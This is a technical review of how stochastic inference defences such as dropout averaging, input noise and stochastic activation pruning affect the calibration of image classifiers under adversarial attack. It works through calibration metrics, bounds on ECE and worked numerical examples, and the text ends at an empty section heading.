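# Calibration of stochastic inference defences under adversarial attack

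## Adversarial inputs, random inference and calibrated confidence

A stochastic inference defence protects a trained classifier against adversarial inputs by adding randomness each time the classifier runs. The defence may switch off a random part of the network's internal activity, add noise to the input, or perturb the output scores. Its usual purpose is to preserve accuracy by making attacks fail more often. But the randomness also changes the probability that the classifier attaches to its answer. The classifier is calibrated under attack if these probabilities match the rate of correct answers on attacked inputs. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that researchers often overlook calibration under attack, even though an attack aimed at the predicted label also changes the confidence, and both changes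 affect calibration.

### Classifiers and their attackers

A classifier with K classes takes an input x, such as a photograph, and computes a raw score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so they are positive and sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.

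An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a classifier err. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) requires the changed input x′ to lie within a distance ε of a natural input x, and assumes that so small a change does not alter the true class. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel, known as the ℓ∞ norm. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. A figure for accuracy or calibration under attack means little without the value of ε.

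The attacker's knowledge matters as much. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be all the class probabilities or just the winning label, and some systems limit the number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker always knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep the particular random draw secret, as long as the defence makes a fresh one at each run and queries cannot reveal it, but the distribution of the draws stays public.

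Two attacks recur in this literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input and, in a single step, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, moving the input back inside the permitted region whenever it leaves. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better. FGSM's inventors meant it as a demonstration, and Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only attack in an evaluation, since many defences withstand it almost perfectly but fail against other attacks. For the same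 reason, calibration measured only under FGSM may not hold under other attacks.

### One random pass or an average of many

The base network is the trained network run without injected randomness, so the same input always gives the same probabilities. With a stochastic defence, each run, called a random pass, draws a random quantity r and returns a probability vector p(x, r) for the input x. In stochastic activation pruning, for instance, r determines which internal activations the defence sets to zero. Two random passes on the same image can differ in confidence and even in the predicted class.

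A system can return the result of a single random pass, or it can run S passes and return the averaged prediction,

$$\bar p(x)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(x,r_s).$$

If three passes give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, the averaged prediction gives it 0.7. A single-pass system and an averaging system that share every trained weight are still different classifiers for calibration purposes, so a calibration figure for one does not apply to the other. For a single-pass system, the relevant confidence is that of each pass, scored against whether that pass was right. For an averaging system, it is the largest entry of the mean probability vector, scored against whether that entry belongs to the true class.

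### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its share of correct predictions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. If fewer are right, the classifier is over-confident at that level; if more are right, it is under-confident.

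The probability in this definition is taken over a population of inputs, and an attacker changes that population. The usual methods for correcting confidence fit the correction on held-out data and assume that later inputs come from the same distribution. Good calibration on ordinary photographs therefore does not guarantee good calibration on attacked ones. There is also evidence that poor calibration is connected to adversarial vulnerability. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, sorted the test images of three standard datasets into ten equal groups by how small a change would flip the network's prediction. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, and on the two CIFAR datasets of small photographs, calibration was worst for the most easily flipped images. The trend was similar on the larger ImageNet collection,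 except that the most easily flipped images were relatively well calibrated. These measurements show where a network is over-confident on clean images, so its calibration under attack needs to be measured separately.

A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and an over-confident one falls below it. The diagram shows at which confidence levels a classifier is miscalibrated and in which direction. It does not show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues note, so a large departure from the diagonal may come from only a few inputs.

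The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n predictions in M bins, n_m of them in bin m, it is

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where acc_m is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf_m the mean confidence there. Zero is the best value. Because of the absolute value, ECE does not distinguish over-confidence from under-confidence, and it usually covers only the top class. It also contains no reward for being right. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the example of a set of images, half dogs and half cats, with a model that outputs 0.5 for every one: its calibration is perfect and its answers are useless.

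The choice of bins is a further difficulty, and it can push the figure either way. Wide bins hide error, because over-confident and under-confident predictions inside the same bin cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that binning can never raise the true calibration error and can conceal nearly all of it. They also measured the effect on an ImageNet classifier, after a standard correction of its confidence: 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the real value was at least twice that. (Their main figures use a root-mean-square version of the error; they report the same pattern for ECE.)

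When data are scarce, narrow bins can instead make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a bin holds ten predictions at confidence 0.7 from a perfectly calibrated model, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11 between accuracy and confidence, which ECE counts as miscalibration. With small samples, a perfectly calibrated model can even score worse than a mediocre one, according to *Random Forest Calibration* (2025). No number of bins suits every case, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with several. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of clinical classifiers, ECE changed moderately across 5, 15, 20 and 50 bins, but the direction of the main comparison, between positive and negative cases, stayed the same. Without such a check, a difference of one or two hundredths in ECE between a defended and an undefended network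 deserves little trust.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The simpler top-label Brier score uses only the confidence, comparing it with 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both forms respond to accuracy as well as calibration, and one can split the score into a calibration part and a remainder that depends on how well the probabilities separate the cases. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, observes that this split stops being useful when nearly every prediction has its own distinct probability, as happens with neural networks, unless one groups the predictions. A fall in the Brier score under attack may therefore mean that the defence kept more labels right, improved calibration, or both.

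### A lower bound on ECE

Many papers on defences report accuracy under attack and, if anything further, the mean confidence. Those two numbers already constrain ECE. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m|\;\ge\;\Bigl|\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m)\Bigr|=|\mathrm{acc}-\mathrm{conf}|,$$

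where acc and conf without a subscript are the accuracy and mean confidence over all n predictions. The last step holds because the bin averages, weighted by bin size, add up to the overall average. Nothing in the argument depends on how many bins there are or where their edges lie. Both numbers must, however, come from the same attacked inputs and from the same kind of output, single passes or averaged predictions.

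The bound is exact when the bins are all over-confident or all under-confident, and a strong attack on an over-confident network tends to make them all over-confident. If accuracy falls to zero, it is zero in every bin, so ECE equals the mean confidence. A gap of zero between mean confidence and accuracy does not imply that ECE is zero. For example, if half the predictions have confidence 0.9, the other half have confidence 0.3, and 60% of each half are right, then mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, but ECE with separate bins for the two halves is 0.3.

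Early results on undefended networks show how large the bound can be. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and drove a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% error at an average confidence of 79.3%. Its ECE was therefore at least about 0.79, although nobody had computed it. A maxout network, a deeper model, misread 89.4% of the attacked digits at an average confidence of 97.6%. If that average covers all the digits, ECE was at least 0.87. If it covers only the misread ones, the bound drops to about 0.78, assuming the correct predictions had the lowest possible confidence. Papers often report average confidence for errors alone, which should not be confused with the average over all inputs.

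There is indeed a lowest possible confidence. K probabilities that sum to one cannot all be smaller than 1/K, so the largest of them is at least 1/K. If accuracy under attack falls below 1/K, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}\ge \frac{1}{K}-\mathrm{acc}.$$

A model that is nearly always wrong therefore cannot be calibrated, however much randomness flattens its probabilities. At zero accuracy, the minimum calibration error is 0.5 with two classes, 0.1 with ten and 0.001 with a thousand. With a thousand classes, a defence could in principle come close to calibration by giving almost uniform probabilities, but its predictions would be useless.

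### Why accuracy does not establish reliability

Suppose two defended models with ten classes face the same attack. Model A is right on 60% of the attacked inputs and gives every prediction a confidence of 95%. Model B is right on 30% and gives every prediction a confidence of 30%. These numbers are invented, and the figures below follow from them by arithmetic. For the full Brier score, each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes.

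| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 60% | 30% |
| Confidence | 95% | 30% |
| ECE | 0.35 | 0 |
| Top-label Brier score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Full Brier score, summed over classes (lower is better) | 0.76 | 0.86 |

A is more accurate, so it is the better defence for someone who must act on every answer, but B is better calibrated. B also has the better top-label Brier score, though A is ahead on the full Brier score because that form also penalises B for placing so little probability on the true class. If a paper reports "the Brier score" without its formula, readers can't tell which form it used.

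The difference matters when someone uses the confidence to decide what to do. A common rule accepts predictions above some confidence threshold and defers the rest, for example to a human expert. Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as a deferral. Accepting is then better only if the chance of error is below one in ten, so the threshold is 0.9. Out of 1,000 attacked inputs, the rule accepts every answer from A, and the 400 wrong ones do as much harm as 4,000 deferrals. It defers all 1,000 answers from B, so the less accurate model leads to a quarter of the harm.

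This person first needs A's confidence to fall to its true success rate. Rescaling every 0.95 to 0.60 would stop the losses, but the rule would then defer all 1,000 inputs, including the 600 that A answers correctly. To use those answers, the person also needs the confidence to be higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) separates these two properties. A correction that raises or lowers all confidences while keeping their order can repair calibration, but it rarely changes which inputs the rule accepts first. With a perfect ordering, A could answer 600 inputs without error and defer 400. B is already calibrated and lacks only the ordering, but even a perfect ordering would let it answer only 300, so its user needs enough experts to handle the other 700.

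Such a rule also applies to ordinary inputs, so a defence that lowers confidence everywhere will send more unattacked cases to the expert. This is why Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a defence that rejects inputs to plot how accuracy on clean data changes with the rejection threshold.

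## How averaging over random passes changes the stated probability

Averaging over random passes tends to lower a classifier's confidence. The averaged prediction is never more confident than the individual passes are on average, but it can be more confident than the base network, because noise inside a network can shift the scores as well as spread them out.

### The average and its own passes

Let k* be the class that the averaged prediction ranks first. In any single pass, the probability of k* is at most the largest probability in that pass. Averaging over S passes gives

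$$\max_k \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p_k(x,r_s)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p_{k^*}(x,r_s)\;\le\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\max_k p_k(x,r_s).$$

Averaging the passes gives a lower confidence than the mean of their individual confidences only when they disagree about the label. The two are equal only if k*, the class with the highest average probability, comes first or ties for first in every pass. Suppose three passes over two classes give "cat" 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The averaged confidence and the mean confidence are both 0.8. If the third pass instead gives "cat" 0.2, it predicts "dog" at 0.8. The mean confidence is then 0.83, but the averaged prediction is "cat" at 0.63.

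When random passes agree on a wrong answer, averaging them leaves the error as confident as before. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes this in a detector of coughs in sound recordings. The detector used Monte Carlo dropout, which sets random activations to zero on each pass, and the average of 20 passes stayed close to the base network's output. Many errors recurred across passes with high certainty.

In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) use the inequality to derive a result about the calibration of ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose probabilities are averaged. If each member's mean confidence equals its accuracy, and the same holds for the averaged prediction, then the averaged prediction cannot be more accurate than the mean accuracy of the members. So if averaging calibrated members improves accuracy, as people usually hope, the averaged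 prediction is under-confident. Wu and Gales observed this on CIFAR-100. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found mild under-confidence in ensembles that forecast El Niño. These ensembles were still well calibrated, but their ECE was worse than that of almost all their members because confidence had not kept up with accuracy.

Averaging affects entropy as well as top-class confidence. Entropy, which Rahaman and Thiery (2020) also examine in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measures how evenly a probability vector spreads over the classes. The entropy of the averaged prediction is at least the average entropy of the individual passes, and it is usually higher even when all passes agree on the label. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of language models answering mathematical questions, the entropy of the averaged prediction under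 Monte Carlo dropout rose over roughly the first five passes and then levelled off, while the individual passes stayed about equally sharp. The added entropy therefore came from differences between the passes.

### Why the base network obeys no such rule

The base network runs without noise, so it is not one of the random passes. Its output generally differs from their average because the network is a nonlinear function. In particular, the noise can shift the mean of the raw class scores, or logits.

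Noise that averages zero can still change the stated probability. Many networks use rectified units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Suppose a unit receives −1 in the base network, so it outputs 0. Adding noise of +2 or −2, with equal probability, makes its input +1 or −3 and its output 1 or 0, which raises its mean output from 0 to 0.5. Suppose also that the unit adds four times its output to the top class's lead, which is 1 in the base network. The lead is then 5 in half the passes and 1 in the others. With two classes, the confidence is 0.73 in the base network and 0.86 in the averaged prediction. A shift in the other direction could equally lower the confidence or change the label.

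With more than two classes, averaging over noisy passes can raise confidence even if the noise doesn't change the mean logits. For example, if the top class of ten has a probability of 0.30 and the other nine share the rest equally, adding 2 to the top logit in half the passes and subtracting 2 in the others gives that class probabilities of 0.76 and 0.05, which average 0.41. Large noise pulls the top class's average probability towards 0.5, so a class that starts at 0.30 gains confidence.

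### Gaussian noise on a two-class margin

With two classes, noise on the logit margin that is symmetric about zero lowers the averaged confidence and never flips the averaged label. Let m be the margin without noise, the logit of the predicted class minus that of the other, so the confidence without noise is sigmoid(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Symmetric noise makes m + a and m − a equally likely, and for any positive m and nonzero a, the mean of sigmoid(m + a) and sigmoid(m − a) lies between 0.5 and sigmoid(m).

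Gaussian noise with standard deviation s allows a convenient formula. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, derives it in three steps. The first replaces the sigmoid with Φ, the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution, after stretching Φ so that both curves have the same slope at zero:

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(a)\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\pi/8}\;a\right).$$

The second step averages over the noise. For Φ this is exact, and the answer is another Φ with a smaller argument. The third step changes Φ back into a sigmoid:

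$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sigmoid}(m+sZ)\right]\approx\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right),\qquad Z\sim N(0,1).$$

According to *Low Complexity Approximate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Sparse Online Learning* (2021), the two curves never differ by more than 0.02. Since the derivation swaps them twice, the total error is at most 0.04, and often far smaller. For m = 3 and s = 3, the square root is 2.13 and the formula lowers the confidence from 0.953 to 0.804. Numerical integration gives 0.806. Softmax over many classes has no such closed form. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) therefore replaces it with a separate sigmoid for each class, applies the formula to each and rescales the results to sum to one.

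The formula has the same form as temperature scaling, the standard correction for over-confidence, which divides all logits by one constant T before the softmax. Values of T above 1 lower every confidence, and no value changes the predicted class. Noise with s = 3 affects a two-class margin almost exactly as T = 2.13 does. If s is the same for every input, a single division can therefore replace the random passes with far less computation.

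Random passes can do more than a single temperature only if the noise s varies between inputs. With a margin of m = 3, the averaged confidence is 0.93 when s = 1 and 0.80 when s = 3. The base network gives both inputs 0.95, so any single temperature would also give them equal confidence. If the input with more noise is also more likely to be wrong, the noise adds information that the base network's confidence lacked. Whether attacked inputs have a larger s has to be tested, and an attacker can also increase m. At s = 3, a margin of 6.3 in favour of the wrong class brings the averaged confidence back to 0.95.

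### The same noise against three accuracies

Whether the new confidence is better calibrated depends on the accuracy. Suppose every input has m = 3 and s = 3, so the defence lowers every confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 without changing a label. The table gives the gap, confidence minus accuracy, for three possible accuracies.

| Accuracy | Gap at confidence 0.95 | Gap at confidence 0.80 | Effect of the noise |
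|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | −0.15 | harms calibration |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 | repairs it |
| 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.799 | barely matters |

The first row could describe ordinary inputs, and the last could describe a strong white-box attack. If a network meets both, the noise would make its confidence less accurate on the ordinary inputs, where it was right before, and leave it badly wrong on the attacked ones. Even unlimited noise of this kind could only lower a two-class confidence to 0.5, the minimum that gives the lower bound on ECE in the previous section.

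### Separating lower confidence from recovered labels

A defence that shifts the mean logits can also change predictions, and some of the changes may turn wrong labels into right ones. Writing Δ for the value with the defence minus the value without it, on the same inputs, the two effects add up exactly:

$$\Delta(\mathrm{conf}-\mathrm{acc})=\Delta\mathrm{conf}-\Delta\mathrm{acc}.$$

Suppose an attack leaves a hypothetical base network with 10% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.95, and averaging over random passes changes these to 40% and 0.80. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.85 to 0.40. Of this 0.45 improvement, 0.15 comes from lower confidence and 0.30 from higher accuracy. This split applies to the overall gap, and ECE changes by the same amount only if every bin is over-confident both before and after averaging.

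Of the two contributions, only recovered labels show that the defence has resisted part of the attack. Temperature scaling can also lower confidence, without any randomness. A fair test of a stochastic defence therefore includes the base network as a control, with its temperature T chosen so that its mean confidence on the attacked inputs equals that of the averaged prediction. Such a T exists for any mean confidence between 1/K and 1, because raising T lowers the base network's confidence continuously from 1 to 1/K. In the example, the control has confidence 0.80, accuracy 10% and a gap of 0.70. The defence's gap is 0.40, and the difference of 0.30 equals the 30 points of accuracy it recovers.

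If the defence also has a lower ECE than the control at equal accuracy, the randomness must have lowered confidence by different amounts on different inputs, mainly where the model was overconfident. If accuracy and ECE are both the same, there is little reason to run the extra passes.

A temperature matched on attacked inputs is only a diagnostic, because operators don't know the attack in advance. In a comparison of deployable systems, T has to come from held-out clean data. Gardoș (2026) made such a comparison in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, using unattacked real and generated images of political figures. The arms included the base network, one dropout pass, the average of 20 dropout passes, and temperature scaling fitted on validation images. Comparing one pass with 20 shows what averaging adds beyond the noise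 itself, and the temperature arm shows what a correction without noise can do.

The averaged prediction may need its own temperature, and the order of averaging and scaling then matters. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that scaling the members before averaging can change the final label, unlike scaling the average. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the probabilities first, then raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. On small training sets, this could halve the ECE of a standard ensemble. Wu and Gales compared both orders on CIFAR-100. For an ensemble of LeNets, an old and weak type of image network, ECE was 0.116 without any temperature, 0.032 with temperatures applied before averaging and 0.022 with one applied afterwards. For three stronger architectures, the two orders differed by less than 0.003.

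### Four ways to turn passes into a confidence

Instead of averaging probabilities, a system could average the logits and apply the softmax once at the end, report the share of passes that predicted the winning class, or return the probability from a single pass. These methods give different confidences from the same noise. The next table shows those confidences for the margin of 3 with noise of 3, calculated by numerical integration. The last column is the standard error, the typical distance between the reported number and its long-run value.

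| What the system reports | Long-run value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability of one pass | 0.89 on average | 0.14 (one pass) |
| Averaged probability | 0.81 | 0.028 (100 passes) |
| Share of votes | 0.84 | 0.037 (100 passes) |
| Probability from averaged logits | 0.95 | 0.014 (100 passes) |

Averaging logits cancels mean-zero noise before the softmax, so the confidence returns to that of the base network. This averaging preserves any shift in the mean logits and any label that the shift recovered, but the noise no longer softens the probabilities.

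A vote share counts the passes that pick a class, regardless of the probability each pass assigns to it. If every pass picks the same class at 0.55, the averaged probability is 0.55 and the vote share is 1. A vote share can therefore be much more over-confident than an average, particularly on an attacked input that nearly every pass misclassifies. A vote share of q over S passes has a standard error of √(q(1−q)/S), which is 0.04 for q = 0.8 and S = 100. An averaged probability with the same mean and number of passes has a standard error no larger than this, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with a given mean varies most when it takes only the values 0 and 1.

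If the system returns a single pass, 16% of runs in this example predict the other class. A single pass also has higher expected confidence than the averaged prediction, which follows from the inequality. More generally, expected confidence never rises as a system averages more passes, so anyone who reports an ECE should state the number of passes.

On clean data, fairly few passes seem to be enough. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 dropout passes for binary classifiers and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. Using fewer passes makes averaging more practical, because computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes. But 10 or 50 passes may not be enough on attacked inputs, where a different share of passes may disagree.

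### What averaging did on unattacked images

*Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout* (Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu, 2019) is an early systematic comparison of ordinary dropout with structured dropout, which removes whole patches, channels or layers. Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu suspected that ordinary dropout makes the passes too similar, because neighbouring positions in an image network carry much the same information and zeroing scattered activations removes little of it. They tested structured dropout on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and on both CIFAR sets, averaging 30 passes and using 20 bins for ECE. They also compared it with an ensemble of five separately trained networks.

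| ECE | No dropout in the convolutional layers | Ordinary dropout | Channel dropout | Layer dropout | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.157 | 0.093 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.050 |

The identity shows that the large improvement on CIFAR-100 came mostly from lowering the confidence of an over-confident network. Ordinary dropout changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and layer dropout raised it by 1.6. If the network without dropout was over-confident in every bin, layer dropout narrowed the gap between its confidence and its accuracy by at least 0.126, and the rise in accuracy accounts for at most about an eighth of that.

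However, some of the difference may come from training rather than random inference, because Zhang and colleagues trained the network in the first column without dropout in its convolutional layers, so it is not the base network of the others. When they held the trained network fixed on CIFAR-10 and varied the number of passes, a single pass was very poorly calibrated, and ECE dropped sharply as they added passes, though less so with ordinary dropout. This is good evidence that averaging itself improves calibration. But the main comparison does not include temperature scaling, and none of the tests used adversarial inputs. An attack might push every pass towards the same wrong class, which would remove the diversity that structured dropout relies on.

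Zhang and colleagues argue that greater diversity between passes reduces calibration error if the average quality of the passes stays constant. That depends on whether the networks are over-confident or under-confident. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to make networks under-confident. Averaging then increased ECE from 0.066 for individual dropout models to 0.076 for their average on CIFAR-10, and from 0.049 to 0.091 on CIFAR-100. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports that ensembling also compounded under-confidence with three ways of building ensembles, and with label smoothing, which trains a network on softened labels. Lower confidence improved calibration in one set of experiments and worsened it in the other, as in the first two rows of the table of accuracies.

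*Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, AAAI 2021) gives partial evidence of how much randomness improves calibration beyond temperature scaling. Its network has a layer that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each activation and draws the activation from that Gaussian, and training rewards large standard deviations. The paper reports calibration on the CIFAR datasets for two architectures, with 100 samples per image, and every ECE was measured after temperature scaling. With an ordinary temperature, the conventional networks had ECEs between 0.009 and 0.025, and the stochastic ones between 0.008 and 0.019. The stochastic network had the lower ECE in all four pairs, by 0.001 to 0.006.

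Those differences are small enough that a change of bins could matter. A version that made the temperature depend on each image's predicted noise did somewhat better, improving on the conventional networks by 0.005 to 0.010. This fits the idea that noise is most useful when its size varies informatively between inputs, although here too the networks being compared were trained differently.

Yu and colleagues also tested the method as a defence, averaging gradients over several random draws when they built the attacks. But they ran these tests on MNIST digits, with a smaller network and a different form of the training reward, and reported only accuracy. The paper therefore shows calibration in one stochastic network and robustness in another, but doesn't measure whether a single network can have both.

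Random masking of the final classification layer gives the least direct evidence, although its figures are the most striking. In *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first tried masking a random subset of that layer's weights at inference. Confidence fell, but accuracy also fell as the masked share grew. By the identity, lost accuracy cancels part of the benefit of lower confidence, and a large enough loss reverses it.

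They therefore applied the masks during training instead. They froze the rest of the network, retrained the final layer under random masks, and ran the finished network without any. ECE dropped from 0.041 to 0.009 on CIFAR-10 with one architecture and from 0.179 to 0.014 on CIFAR-100 with another. Their step-by-step test on CIFAR-100 suggests that masking the outputs accounted for the smaller part of the improvement. Masked retraining alone lowered ECE from 0.160 to 0.131, and it fell to 0.029 only when the masks also blocked the training updates to the hidden weights.

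The finished network is deterministic, so these results concern a training method and cannot support a claim about random passes. Ni and colleagues tested the network on blurred, noisy and compressed images, where its ECE stayed relatively low. They did not test it on adversarial examples, which differ from these corruptions because an attacker chooses the change to mislead the network.

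## Stochastic activation pruning and its calibration evidence

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) makes a trained network random by setting some of its activations to zero on every pass and scaling up the rest. It requires no further training. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* and concluded that it makes image classifiers more accurate and better calibrated under attack. They support the accuracy claim with numbers, but their evidence for better calibration is a set of curves that several explanations would fit.

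### The algorithm

SAP treats each layer in turn, after the layer's nonlinearity. Suppose the layer has activations h₁, h₂ and so on. SAP gives each one a share of the layer's total size,

$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|},$$

and draws r activations at random with these probabilities. It draws with replacement, so a large activation may come up several times. An activation that never comes up becomes zero. The chance of missing one draw is 1 − p_j and the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p_j)^r, so activation j survives with the keep probability

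$$q_j=1-(1-p_j)^r.$$

SAP then divides each survivor by its own keep probability and passes the result to the next layer.

In this example, a layer has activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, and r = 4. The last column gives the standard deviation of the new value divided by the original activation, which equals √((1 − q)/q).

| Activation | Chance per draw | Keep probability | Value if kept | Relative noise |
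|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 4.60 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 3.95 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 3.39 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.91 | 1.38 |

Dividing by q_j leaves each activation's expected value unchanged. Activation j becomes h_j/q_j with probability q_j and zero otherwise, so its mean is h_j. For the largest activation here, the mean is 0.87 × 4.60 ≈ 4.

The number of draws sets the amount of noise. With very many draws, nearly every activation survives, the divisors approach 1, and SAP approaches the base network. Dhillon and colleagues mostly use as many draws as the layer has activations. They call this setting SAP-100, although not all of the activations survive. In a wide layer at this setting, the survival probability q is close to 1 − e^(−h/h̄), where h̄ is the layer's mean absolute activation. An activation equal to the mean survives 63% of the time. One at a tenth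 of the mean survives less than 10% of the time, and when it does, the division raises it to slightly above the mean. Most of the relative noise therefore falls on small activations.

SAP shifts the expected value of the network's output because the next layer is nonlinear. Suppose a rectified unit in that layer subtracts the second activation from the first. In the base network, it outputs 4 − 3 = 1. Under SAP, the rectifier's input still averages 1, but in about 12% of passes the 3 survives and the 4 does not. The rectifier then turns −3.95 into zero, which raises the unit's mean output to 1.48. The following layer prunes these shifted values, so each layer preserves only the expected value of the activations it receives.

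Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge that SAP would match the base network in expectation if the network were linear, but they found that it performs similarly in practice. The difference matters more for confidence, because a shift in the mean logits can raise or lower it.

### What the game-theoretic argument establishes

The authors' case for randomness comes from game theory. The defender draws a pruned network m from a policy π, the attacker draws a change δ to the input from a policy ρ, and the attacker gains whatever loss J the defender suffers. The defender therefore wants

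$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi,\;\delta\sim\rho}\bigl[J(m,\,x+\delta,\,y)\bigr].$$

In zero-sum games like this one, the best strategies are generally random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always makes the same move loses to anyone who knows what that move is.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Half of the inputs are blue and sit at 0 on a line, and the other half are red, divided equally between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any input by up to 1. One classifier labels inputs red only to the left of −½, and another only to the right of ½. If the defender uses either classifier alone, the attacker can cause every input to be misclassified. If the defender instead tosses a fair coin to choose a classifier for each input, the attacker must guess which way to move the blue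 inputs and fails half the time, so the error rate drops from 1 to ¾.

But the coin has to be fair. If the defender uses the left-hand classifier nine times out of ten, the attacker moves every blue input left and the error rate is 0.95. A deterministic classifier that always answers "blue" is wrong on only half of the inputs. Randomness helped in the example because the defender had just two poor classifiers to choose from. Gnecco-Heredia, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2023), in *Randomization for adversarial robustness*, prove that with two classes, for any randomised classifier, some deterministic one does better under attack. For more than two classes, Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, construct data on which switching to a randomised classifier substantially lowers the error rate under the best attack, and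 identify three conditions the data must meet before randomness can help.

So the argument supports looking for a good random policy, and it gives no reason to think that SAP is one. The keep probabilities come from a fixed formula, and no step of the method searches for the policy that minimises the attacker's gain. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, note that Dhillon and colleagues motivate their noise by game theory but offer only empirical results. They add that the real game has infinitely many strategies, so the classical theorems about equilibria do not apply to it directly. (Meunier and colleagues later proved that approximate equilibria do exist when both sides may randomise.)

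The system in the experiments also differs from the one in the argument. A random strategy works because the attacker cannot know which network will answer. Dhillon and colleagues score the average over several passes, which approaches a fixed function of the input as the number of passes grows. With enough passes, the attacker faces something very close to a deterministic classifier. It may still be harder to attack than the base network, for example because its gradient takes a lot of computation to estimate, but no longer because the attacker is uncertain which network will answer.

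### Accuracy under one-step attacks

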